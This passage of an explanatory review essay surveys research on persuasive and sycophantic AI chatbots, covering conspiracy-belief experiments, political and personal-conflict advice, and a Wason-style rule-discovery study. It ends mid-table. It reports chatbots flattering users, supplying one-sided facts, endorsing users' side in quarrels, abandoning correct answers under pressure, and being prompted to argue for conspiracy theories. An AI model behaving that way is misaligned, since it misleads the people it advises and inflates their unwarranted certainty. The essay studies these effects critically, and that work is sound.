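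It also seems to matter little whether people think they are talking to a machine. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes an experiment in which beliefs changed regardless of whether participants perceived the AI as a machine or a person. However, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) found that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved in a debate were more critical of its arguments. These findings are compatible, since a person can examine an argument more critically and still accept it. In three of the debunking experiments combined, people who trusted AI less changed their beliefs less, but even those with fairly low trust moved about 11 points more than the control group.

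None of these tests told participants that the AI would have argued just as well for the other side, which is more relevant than knowing that it is trying to persuade them. The correction in the bunking experiments came closer, because it told people that the AI had misled them. If this had only undercut the AI's earlier arguments, belief should have returned to roughly where it started. It fell further, probably because the second conversation also supplied evidence against the theory. Researchers could separate these effects by telling some participants only that a coin toss had decided which side the AI argued, and then asking them to rate the theory again.

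It isn't obvious that participants should have resisted more. When standard GPT-4o debunked a theory, only 4.5 per cent of its checked claims were plainly false. Someone who ignored its claims because an AI had made them would have missed good evidence.

### McKenna on arguments for hire

The philosopher Robin McKenna, in the draft *Sophistry on Steroids?*, doubts that persuasive AI threatens individual rationality in a new way. McKenna sets aside lies and misuse, and considers AI that gives people real reasons for a conclusion its owners want them to accept. A person who changes their mind after considering those reasons is responding to evidence, as rationality requires. People and AI both make mistakes, so relying on AI would be specially irrational only if AI were much less reliable than the alternatives. Most people can't practically think through most issues alone, and well-informed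 friends are scarce.

McKenna assumed that AI was roughly as persuasive as people, which the contest with the debaters has since made outdated. This only slightly weakens the argument, because a person can respond rationally to an unusually persuasive case if its reasons are good. McKenna also disagrees with *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* less than it seems, because McKenna discusses AI that gives people genuine evidence, while the other article discusses AI that nobody can count on to be truthful.

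When GPT-4o followed the accuracy instruction and argued for a conspiracy theory, most of its claims were true, but it still moved people towards a conclusion that was usually false. A participant who didn't know how the AI had selected its facts may have reasoned well about each one and been misled by the selection.

McKenna worries most about selection. He compares AI to the sophists, teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece who have a reputation for arguing any side for a fee. A person needs good arguments on several sides of an issue and usually relies on other people to supply them. McKenna calls this supply the "marketplace of arguments". Companies or political groups with enough money could use AI to produce so many arguments for their side that arguments for other sides become hard to find. A reader could then weigh every available argument fairly and still become far too confident,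 as Ruth might after reading six true reasons to blame milk.

McKenna also discusses a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* about people who know only their own side of a question. Such a person may have good reasons, but if he cannot answer the other side's, Mill writes, "the rational position for him would be suspension of judgment". McKenna thinks this may ask too much of individuals, who can leave some issues to others, but agrees that something has gone badly wrong if nobody in a society knows both sides.

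A chatbot that can argue any side could help with this, if people ask it to. Ruth could follow her question about milk with one about night shifts, and the same chatbot would probably give her a good case for each. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI argued only the side the researchers gave it. Participants who received a correction after bunking came closest to hearing both sides, but the researchers had already told them that the first side was misleading.

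## Political conversations with chatbots that agree or disagree

In the persuasion and conspiracy experiments, the researchers chose the conclusion the chatbot would argue for. Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues instead told chatbots to take the user's side or to challenge it. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), they report that short political conversations with agreeing chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while those with disagreeing chatbots did the opposite.

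Disagreement can therefore make people less sure of a political opinion, at least for a while. But the changes were small, and people preferred to talk to the chatbots that agreed with them.

### Four kinds of conversation

The three experiments had 3,285 participants, with fairly similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, talked briefly with GPT-4o, then rated both again. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four conditions. One chatbot was told to validate the participant's view, another was told to question it and open the participant up to other perspectives, and a third was the default model. In the control group, the chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats.

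The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to find out why the conversations had an effect.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeing chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The default model did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

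Changes in extremity of that size would move someone at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 to about 73 or 68. Participants who started near the end of the scale had little room to become more extreme, so the effect on people with milder views may have been larger. The effects may also be less consistent than the averages suggest. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) says that the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots in the same experiments "sometimes" shifted attitudes.

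Certainty is the closer of the two measures to suspended judgement, because someone at the midpoint of the gun-control scale may firmly believe in moderate controls. But Rathje and colleagues chose divisive topics on which most people already have a view, so their results are about whether people hold an existing opinion more or less firmly. The results provide little evidence about people who had not yet formed an opinion.

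The agreeing chatbots also led people to rate themselves more highly, compared with the average person, on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People get hardly any new evidence about their intelligence from a few minutes of political conversation, so these higher ratings are a clearer sign of overconfidence than the rise in political certainty, which researchers can't check against a right answer.

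### Who seems biased

Participants tended to see the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although both had instructions on how to treat the participant's opinion. This is some of the most direct evidence that users mistake agreement for independent confirmation, although people can call a source unbiased without relying on it. Ruth made the same mistake when she gave the chatbot's agreement as much weight as the doctor's verdict.

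In an experiment by Sun and Wang, participants often saw an AI as more authentic when it subtly adjusted its position to match theirs. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun thinks people can often recognise excessive flattery but have more trouble spotting a shift of opinion in a neutral tone. Agreement without flattery also increased trust, but Conlon and Schwardmann note that participants' attitudes to self-driving cars, the topic of the conversation, stayed largely the same.

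The bias ratings also raise the possibility that many people dismissed the disagreeing chatbot, which could explain why the effect was so small. An average fall of 2.28 points could come from one person in five moving about 11 points while the rest ignored the chatbot. Since opinions did become less extreme and less certain on average, some people must have either taken the chatbot's points seriously, even if they thought it was biased, or adjusted their ratings because they guessed that the researchers hoped for more moderate answers.

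If dismissal limits the effect, a chatbot that challenges people politely should do better than a blunt one. *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which 1,035 US adults discussed gun regulation, Ukraine, energy policy or the budget deficit with a chatbot that challenged their views. One version was blunt. Another hedged and acknowledged the participant's position, and a third also paraphrased their statements and asked questions. People who talked with the third version ended with less extreme views and more intellectual humility, which is roughly a readiness to accept that one may be wrong. This humility is closer to suspended judgement than a moderate opinion is, because it can lead someone to reopen a question without changing their answer.

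The conspiracy debunking experiments reduced belief much more, by over 10 points. One likely reason is that most of the conspiracy theories were false, so the chatbot had strong evidence to offer. Views on abortion or gun control depend partly on values, so facts alone would not settle them. The chatbots also had different tasks. The debunking model had to talk people out of a belief, while Rathje's disagreeing chatbot was supposed to open them up to other views.

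### One-sided facts and warm words

An agreeing chatbot usually tells users that their view makes sense and also supplies facts that support it. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the two by using two versions of both the agreeing and the disagreeing chatbot, one that supplied facts and one that didn't.

When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the agreeing one ended with more extreme opinions than people who talked to the disagreeing one. When the chatbots gave no facts, Rathje and colleagues found no difference in how extreme people's opinions were. They conclude that one-sided facts made people more extreme and certain, while validation made them enjoy the conversation.

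The result without facts is only weak evidence against a small effect of validation. If the participants were split evenly, each version had only about 240 people, and the effects in the earlier experiments were only 2 or 3 points. Validation may also matter over a longer period, since people who enjoy a conversation are more likely to come back and hear more one-sided facts.

Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern in a separate experiment on decisions. The share of arguments supporting the user's side predicted the effect on people's choices better than the chatbot's level of agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. They did not vary these features separately, so this is only a correlation.

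For Ruth, this means that a neutral-sounding chatbot could do as much harm as a flattering one if it listed six facts about milk and left out her night shifts. Without compliments, its bias would be harder for her to notice. A friendly chatbot that mentioned the night shifts would give her a better reason to wait for the test.

### What people like and what makes them think

In all their experiments, Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeing chatbots to disagreeing ones and chose to talk to them. Hall and Hart (2026) tested whether liking a chatbot is linked to thinking harder, in an experiment described by Lee (2026) in the Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with an agreeing chatbot, a challenging chatbot or a default model.

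People liked the agreeing chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked with the one that challenged them wrote longer replies, developed their thoughts in more depth and felt they had learned more. Hall and Hart take the longer, fuller replies as a sign of greater mental effort. That is reasonable, but people who meet an objection may put that effort into defending what they already think. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision or became less sure of their view.

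The default model was close to the agreeing chatbot on liking, enjoyment and effort. This seems to conflict with Rathje's finding that a default model did not make opinions more extreme. Both can be true if default models are warm but give facts on more than one side. People would enjoy them about as much as an agreeing chatbot, without hearing the one-sided facts that make opinions more extreme. The two experiments also covered different topics, so this explanation needs a direct test.

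Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both how accurate chatbots were and how much people liked them. They tested GPT-5.4-mini without instructions and with three different sets of instructions. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The other two versions were mildly and strongly agreeable. All four scored about the same on general knowledge questions, but their scores differed greatly when a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer.

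Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with a chatbot about stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person used only one version of the chatbot.

| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | Discussions where the opinion moved away from neutral | Discussions where confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
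| Default | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

People rated the objective version lower for respect and satisfaction than any other version, and trusted it less than the default model. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap. The gap doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy scores came from separate tests and the political topics had no right answers. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how readily it agreed, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed.

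The last column of the table, which shows how often confidence fell, is this study's closest measure of suspended judgement. Confidence fell in roughly 21 of about 150 discussions with the objective version and 5 of about 150 with the default model. But it also fell more often with the strongly agreeable version than with the default, which is hard to explain if only disagreement causes doubt. The overall difference between versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no clear difference between versions. The study had no group without a chatbot, so this rise may just reflect people having talked their opinion through.

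In a second study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Here too, more critical feedback got people to do more work. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly agreeable one. But their final emails were no better, which is a reason for caution about the longer replies in Hall and Hart's experiment.

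People also seem to like agreement only up to a point. Neither of Naveed and Fain's agreeable versions received significantly better ratings than the default model. When Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot more agreeable than usual, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to avoid challenging them, but little reason to make its chatbot more agreeable than current ones.

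### Whether confidence changes choices

A person can report more certainty on a questionnaire and still act as before. Conlon and Schwardmann studied choices, most of them with real money at stake. Each of their 1,510 participants completed ten of 30 tasks, which included investing, forecasting and sharing money with a stranger. In one task, people had $3 and could send some of it to another participant. The amount sent would double, but there was a 10 per cent chance it would be lost.

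Participants first said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending little or a substantial amount. They then either decided at once or first talked for a few minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. One version of the chatbot imitated ordinary consumer products, while the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their initial leaning.

The ordinary version was sycophantic. About 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it agreed more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks. Yet it moved people away from their initial leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this by comparing people who leaned towards a higher choice with people who leaned towards a lower one. The first group's choices fell by 0.113 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's choices vary), and the second group's rose by 0.103.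 The change in the gap between them was:

−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, so the conversation closed about a fifth of it. But 82 per cent of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups further apart.

This is probably because people already had reasons for their own side in mind. If someone is leaning towards sending the stranger nothing, another reason to keep the money adds little, but they may not have considered that the amount sent will double. A chatbot that gives three supporting arguments and two opposing ones can therefore moderate a choice. On tasks with a right answer, people who talked with the ordinary version also made smaller errors, which suggests they had learned something useful.

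The more agreeable version raised supporting considerations 77 per cent of the time, and the moderating effect of the advice almost disappeared. The estimated gap between the groups narrowed by 0.033 standard deviations, but the data are compatible with anything from a narrowing of about 0.10 to a widening of about 0.04. There was no sign that the more agreeable version made choices more extreme than having no advice.

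After talking with the ordinary chatbot, people were more certain that they had made the right choice, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer and 0.12 on tasks without one. Their certainty rose even though their choices became more moderate, whereas in Rathje's experiments certainty rose along with extremity. A rise in certainty alone is therefore not enough to tell whether someone has become more entrenched or has heard the other side and reached a better-informed view.

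The more agreeable chatbot raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did but seems to have reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. This is worrying because people became more certain without a matching gain in accuracy. The more agreeable chatbot left average choices almost unchanged, so researchers who looked only at choices would have missed this pattern.

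None of the tasks let people say they were undecided. One came close to measuring inquiry: participants said how much they would pay for a hint before guessing a coin toss. The hint was right 60 per cent of the time, and a correct guess paid $2 more than a wrong one, so the hint was worth 20 cents on average. If agreement makes people stop looking for evidence, they should offer less for such hints after talking with an agreeable chatbot. An average over all 30 tasks can't show whether they did.

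The tasks also differ from politics because participants had read about each decision only moments before stating a leaning, whereas many people have held a view on abortion for years. Conlon and Schwardmann's results therefore apply more easily to someone like Ruth, who leans towards blaming milk but hasn't made up her mind. An ordinary chatbot might well bring up a cause she had neglected. It could affect a committed opponent of gun control differently, though Rathje's default model did not make such people significantly more extreme either.

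### Users who look for agreement

People looked for support for their opinions long before chatbots existed. Psychologists call the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes confirmation bias. Part of it may come from the way people ask questions, without any wish to avoid the truth. Oleg Urminsky, a researcher at Chicago Booth, argues in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026) that people often search in a narrow way that returns results confirming their views. (Psychologists call a related habit, checking cases where an idea should hold, the positive test strategy.)

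Ruth might type "Can milk cause stomach aches?" instead of "What causes stomach aches after breakfast?" An accurate answer to the first question will be mostly about milk. Even without any sycophancy, that answer would give her the one-sided facts that seem to make people more extreme. A less agreeable model would not solve this problem unless it also answered a broader question than she asked.

Lee concludes from Hall and Hart's results that chatbots reflect what people want from them, and argues that users share responsibility because they reward agreement with good ratings and repeat visits. Training on approval can then make agreement a product's default behaviour, so that even a user who wanted to be challenged would have to ask for it.

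*How AI can fuel confirmation bias* suggests that AI might strengthen people's habit of looking for support for what they already believe or want to believe. A chatbot is easy to use, sounds confident and can adapt to its user, so it may be especially good at producing elaborate justifications. It finds supporting articles and connects them into an argument in seconds, whereas someone using a search engine has to do this themselves. The user may come away with a better case for their opinion than they could have built alone.

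Some evidence suggests that people don't turn to AI mainly for confirmation. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather use a chatbot on the current task or save it for a later one. Participants tended to want it on tasks where they later found it useful and enjoyable, and did not favour tasks where it pushed choices further apart. People who used AI at least once a week also moderated their choices more than others did. But the participants had little stake in being right about a coin toss or a stranger's $3. The wish for confirmation is probably stronger when the answer affects how people see themselves, or when they have already acted on it, as Ruth had after months without milk.

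Whether AI amplifies the habit depends on what people would have done without it. Rathje's control group talked about pets, and Conlon and Schwardmann's had no conversation at all, so neither experiment compares a chatbot with a search engine, a partisan news site or a like-minded friend. Someone who usually gets political news from friends on one side might hear more opposing arguments from a default model, but someone who used to read two newspapers and now asks a chatbot to explain why one of them is right would probably hear fewer.

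## Advice on personal conflicts from chatbots that take the user's side

People also ask chatbots who is right in a quarrel, and the chatbot gets only one person's account. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared people whose chatbot took their side with people whose chatbot blamed them. Those whose chatbot took their side ended up more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends.

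This happened in all three experiments. But none included a chatbot that left open who was to blame, so the experiments show less about suspended judgement than the size of the effects suggests.

### One side of the story

Someone describing a quarrel chooses which details to include and can only guess what the other person was thinking. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to give "excessively confident verdicts" on one-sided accounts. One example in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them.

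An adviser can sometimes judge a conflict after hearing only one side. Cheng and colleagues quote a person who left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins, and the park keepers could probably add nothing in that person's defence. People tend to describe their conflicts in their own favour, so an account that still makes the teller look bad is fairly good evidence against them, while one that makes them look good is weak evidence for them. A careful adviser therefore needs more information to clear a user than to blame one, and in many ordinary quarrels won't have enough to do either.

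One dilemma from the experiments shows what an adviser may be missing. A man spends Christmas at his brother's house and quietly tells his parents that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. When his siblings become suspicious, he tells them too, and asks them to keep quiet because he and his wife don't want people to know yet. The brother tells his own wife, who cries for the rest of Christmas. The man asks whether he was in the wrong.

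Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, print the replies that participants read. Both replies filled gaps in the man's account with guesses that suited their verdicts. The agreeing reply cleared him of blame and praised him for managing the news out of consideration for his sister-in-law, although he had given a different reason for the secrecy. The blaming reply called his actions poorly thought out and added that such insensitivity probably explained why she wasn't close to his family, when he had written that she wasn't close to her own.

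A reply that left open who was to blame could sympathise with everyone involved and point out what the man hadn't mentioned, such as whether his wife had agreed to tell people that day and why his brother passed the news on. Perhaps his brother thought she would guess anyway and wanted her to hear it from him. The reply could still suggest contacting her, because the man can be sorry that she was hurt without deciding whose fault it was.

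Developers can instruct a model to do something like suspending judgement. A prompt in *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) tells the model to acknowledge users' feelings without endorsing blame, and to ask questions when important details are missing. It also tells the model not to describe anyone as right or wrong. This goes further than suspending judgement, because an adviser who was only doing that would be willing to blame someone once the facts were clear.

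### What "49 per cent more often" means

Before running the experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49 per cent more often than people. This figure is a difference in percentage points, though Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats it as "49 percent more likely", which sounds like a ratio.

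The comparison with people comes from 3,027 requests for advice that human advisers had also answered. Among replies that took a clear position, people endorsed the user's action 39.1 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 77.2 to 94.3 per cent and averaged about 87, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. If the models had really been 49 per cent more likely to endorse an action, their rate would have been only about 58 per cent. (The headline figure is 49 instead of 48 perhaps because it also takes in the two other sets of prompts.)

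These rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which made up 57 to 86 per cent of the models' replies and 68 per cent of people's. Counting all replies, GPT-4o clearly endorsed the user's action 19 per cent of the time and people did 12 per cent of the time. Some of the omitted replies may have left the matter open, while others accepted the user's version of events by answering the question without comment. The researchers' annotators often disagreed about which was which, so the audit can't show how often the models suspended judgement.

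The second set of prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts where the top-voted comment blamed the writer. The models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of them, but they had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have given about the same result. When the models could answer in their own words, however, they cleared the writer in 56 per cent of cases on average.

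*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) lists five verdicts that the forum allows. One is "Not Enough Info", for posts that leave out details on which the verdict depends. This verdict lets forum users suspend judgement, but the two-verdict test excluded it.

The last set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models endorsed 47 per cent of the statements on which they took a clear position, with a range from 22 to 71 per cent. There was no human comparison for this set.

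Newer models may be less sycophantic. Among conversations from March and April 2026, Anthropic found sycophancy in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 9 per cent of all those seeking personal guidance. On a test built from conversations where earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. Another Claude model did the grading, and Anthropic defined sycophancy differently from Cheng and colleagues, so these figures cannot be compared with theirs.

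### Three experiments

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the writer of one of four forum posts, including the one about the pregnancy. Forum readers had blamed all four writers, and GPT-4o had cleared them. Participants read a reply that either cleared or blamed the writer, then wrote a message to the other person in the story.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to stay polite in both cases. Given the same conversations, the ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions nearly as often as the agreeing chatbot did.

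Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they were in the right. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The average of these three answers measured their willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how participants who got the agreeing reply differed from those who got the blaming one.

| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
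|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Participants were also more likely to apologise or admit fault in their messages after a reply that blamed them (75 per cent) than after one that agreed with them (50 per cent). The effects were smaller in the live conversations, perhaps because people knew more about their own quarrels and had already formed a view of them.

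As in the political experiments, people preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In the live conversations, their wish to use it again was 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale. Their trust in its ability was 0.43 points higher and their trust in its integrity was 0.45 points higher, both on scales from 0 to 7.

Using a warmer tone or labelling the reply as coming from a person made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, which fits the idea that users treat agreement as independent confirmation. Yet in the live conversations, fewer than 10 per cent of the agreeing chatbot's replies mentioned how the other person might see things.

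### The missing neutral chatbot

The comparison chatbot blamed the user, much like the reply that blamed the man for his Christmas announcement, rather than pointing out what the user hadn't mentioned. The experiments therefore compared two chatbots that both took a side. In the live conversations, people's average conviction of being right was about 5.2 with the agreeing chatbot and 4.2 with the blaming one. This gap doesn't show how much each chatbot changed people's conviction. Nearly all of it would be due to the blaming chatbot if one that left blame open had produced an average of 5.1, and to the agreeing chatbot if that average had been 4.3.

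It is also unclear which group had more people who suspended judgement. An average of 4.2 is close to the middle of the scale, but it may come from a mix of people who blamed themselves and people who didn't. If the chatbot talked someone with good reason to be unsure into accepting the blame, that person had stopped suspending judgement too.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no neutral condition. They had found that people often read neutral replies as implicitly taking their side. If that is typical, a chatbot can't keep the question of blame open just by avoiding it. It would have to tell users plainly that it doesn't know who was at fault.

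Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those with an agreeing chatbot blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral one did, and were no worse at considering that person's perspective. This suggests that much of the gap in Cheng's experiments may have come from the chatbot that blamed people, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

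### Warning people about agreement

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether warning people that a chatbot tends to agree with its users leads them to give its agreement less weight. All 2,610 participants discussed a conflict of their own with an agreeing chatbot, and some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong.

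People who saw the warning trusted the chatbot less and rated it as slightly less objective. They were also less convinced that they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. That difference could be chance, though the true reduction could be as large as a fifth. The researchers suggest that agreement may affect people partly by making them feel understood, which the warning did not change. People may also have kept the reasons the chatbot gave them after they stopped trusting it.

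A simpler explanation is that the chatbot's agreement had raised participants' conviction only a little, and the warning therefore had little to undo. Every participant talked with an agreeing chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how large that effect was.

### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. In three groups, each person had 12 conversations about personal matters with a chatbot that was agreeing, neutral or challenging, depending on the group. A fourth group had no conversations. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be doing something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

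Earlier research had found that feeling understood by a partner makes people more intellectually humble. Participants felt increasingly understood by the agreeing chatbot, but by the end they were about as humble as people who used the neutral one (an estimated difference of 0.01 standard deviations). They were not significantly more certain of their views than the neutral group, but they were more certain than people who used the challenging chatbot. A general questionnaire about humility could still miss a change in how someone sees a particular quarrel.

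A shorter experiment by the same team, with 592 people, came closer to measuring whether people keep a question open. Compared with people who talked to a neutral chatbot, those who talked to an agreeing one felt more strongly, by 0.26 standard deviations, that they had discussed their situation enough. They also expected that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand them would take more effort. Yet a friend who knows both people in a quarrel may be able to explain the other side. An agreeing chatbot could therefore lead someone to stop inquiring without changing their opinion. The researchers did not check whether participants went on to talk to anyone.

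### People who want support

Someone who has just had an argument may want comfort, and a list of missing facts could seem cold. Many friends would take their side for the evening and not think about it again. On this view, it is a mistake to treat a chatbot's sympathy as a judgement about who was right.

But the agreeing replies in Cheng's imagined conflicts did take a position on who was at fault, by telling people that they were not in the wrong, and a reply can comfort someone without doing that. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. They scored how much each reply soothed the writer and, separately, how much it endorsed the writer's view of what had happened and who was to blame. The two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.04). The model soothed more than it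 did by default when told to answer as either a close friend or a therapist, but it endorsed the writer's view more as a friend and less as a therapist.

Users may not notice the difference. Untrained raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, and missed 40 per cent of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. A person who wanted only sympathy could therefore also have their side of the conflict endorsed without noticing.

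The objection is stronger when the user is in danger. Asking a woman who describes a violent partner to consider his side could harm her. The live experiment deliberately used ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, so it didn't test such cases. But the woman can act without reaching a judgement, just as Ruth could stop drinking milk if her throat swelled. A chatbot can help her find somewhere safe to stay without first deciding who was to blame for the argument.

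## A rule-discovery experiment with confirming and unbiased examples

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave people a number puzzle. Unlike most quarrels and political questions, the puzzle has an agreed right answer, so it is easier to tell when someone who becomes more confident is wrong. Of the people who worked on it with an ordinary chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the answer, and the group became slightly more confident. Of those who saw examples picked at random, 29.5 per cent found it, and the group's confidence fell sharply.

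That fall in confidence is close to a return to suspended judgement. Batista and Griffiths also argue that a sycophantic source can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly but doesn't know how the source picks its examples.

### Wason's puzzle

The puzzle comes from psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 paper, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule. The students wrote down their own triples and heard whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

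Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, after testing fewer than four triples on average. One of them tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, heard that all four fitted, and announced that the rule was to add two each time. But both her rule and the real one allow all four triples, so the answers gave her no reason to prefer hers. She needed to try a triple like 1-2-50, which breaks her rule but fits the real one.

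She was using the positive test strategy, checking only cases where her idea should hold. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, defend it as a good general method. Someone with a theory about who catches a rare disease will usually find its mistakes faster by examining people it predicts are at risk than by searching everyone else for cases. The strategy fails in Wason's puzzle because the students' guesses were narrower than the rule, so every example that fitted a guess also fitted the rule.

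Klayman and Ha also discuss "three even numbers", the rule that Batista and Griffiths later used. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" can test 1-3-5, which fits the guess, and learn that it breaks the actual rule. Positive testing can therefore expose the mistake, provided the person picks the triples and gets honest answers, but in Batista and Griffiths's experiment the chatbot picked the triples.

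### A perfect reasoner with a biased source

In their model, a user has seen some evidence and considers several possible rules. She tells the chatbot one guess, *h\**, and it replies with an example, *d*. An unbiased source ignores her guess and draws the example from the true process, with probability p(*d* | true process). A sycophantic source draws it from her guess, with probability p(*d* | *h\**), so she sees what she would expect if she were right.

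The user assumes that the source is unbiased and updates her belief in each rule *h* by Bayes' rule:

new belief in *h* ∝ p(*d* | *h*) × old belief in *h*

With an unbiased source, this eventually leads her to the true rule if she is considering it, and otherwise to the rule that best fits the examples.

An invented example shows what happens with a sycophantic source. Suppose the user's guess allows 5 triples, and the true rule allows those 5 and 45 others. She thinks the two rules are equally likely, so her odds are 1 to 1. The chatbot shows her one of the 5. A random draw would produce that triple one time in 5 if her guess were the rule and one time in 50 under the broader rule, which is ten times less likely, so she multiplies her odds by ten. After a second confirming triple, her odds are 100 to 1, and her credence in her guess has risen from 50 to 99 per cent.

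Giving more weight to the narrower rule is called the size principle. For example, after the numbers 2 and 8, the principle favours "powers of 2" over "even numbers" (*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, 2025). *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) reports support for it across varied datasets. The principle is sound when examples arrive at random, because two draws from 50 triples would rarely both fall among the same 5.

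Here the triples fit the user's guess because she had told the chatbot what it was. The chatbot would have shown her the same triples whichever rule was true, so they should have left her odds between the two rules at 1 to 1. She was in the same position as Wason's student, but she thought she had independent evidence.

One triple from outside the 5 would have refuted her guess. A random draw from the true rule produces such a triple nine times in ten, so 99 users in 100 would see the guess refuted within two draws.

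The chatbot hasn't told her anything false, since every triple it showed her fits the true rule. Batista and Griffiths therefore distinguish this problem from hallucination, in which a model invents things. Suppose Ruth gives a chatbot her food diary, says she suspects milk, and gets back a list of ten days when she drank milk and had a stomach ache. The list may be accurate, but it leaves out the days when she drank milk and felt fine, which could have changed her mind.

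### Why average belief stays the same

Batista and Griffiths prove that sycophantic examples do not change the average belief across many users, even as individual users become more certain. For example, 200 users might all think the two rules above are equally likely. Half guess the narrow rule and half guess the broad one, and the chatbot shows each user one triple that fits their guess.

| Guess | Triple shown | Users | Credence in the narrow rule afterwards |
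|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | One of the 5 | 100 | 10/11 (91%) |
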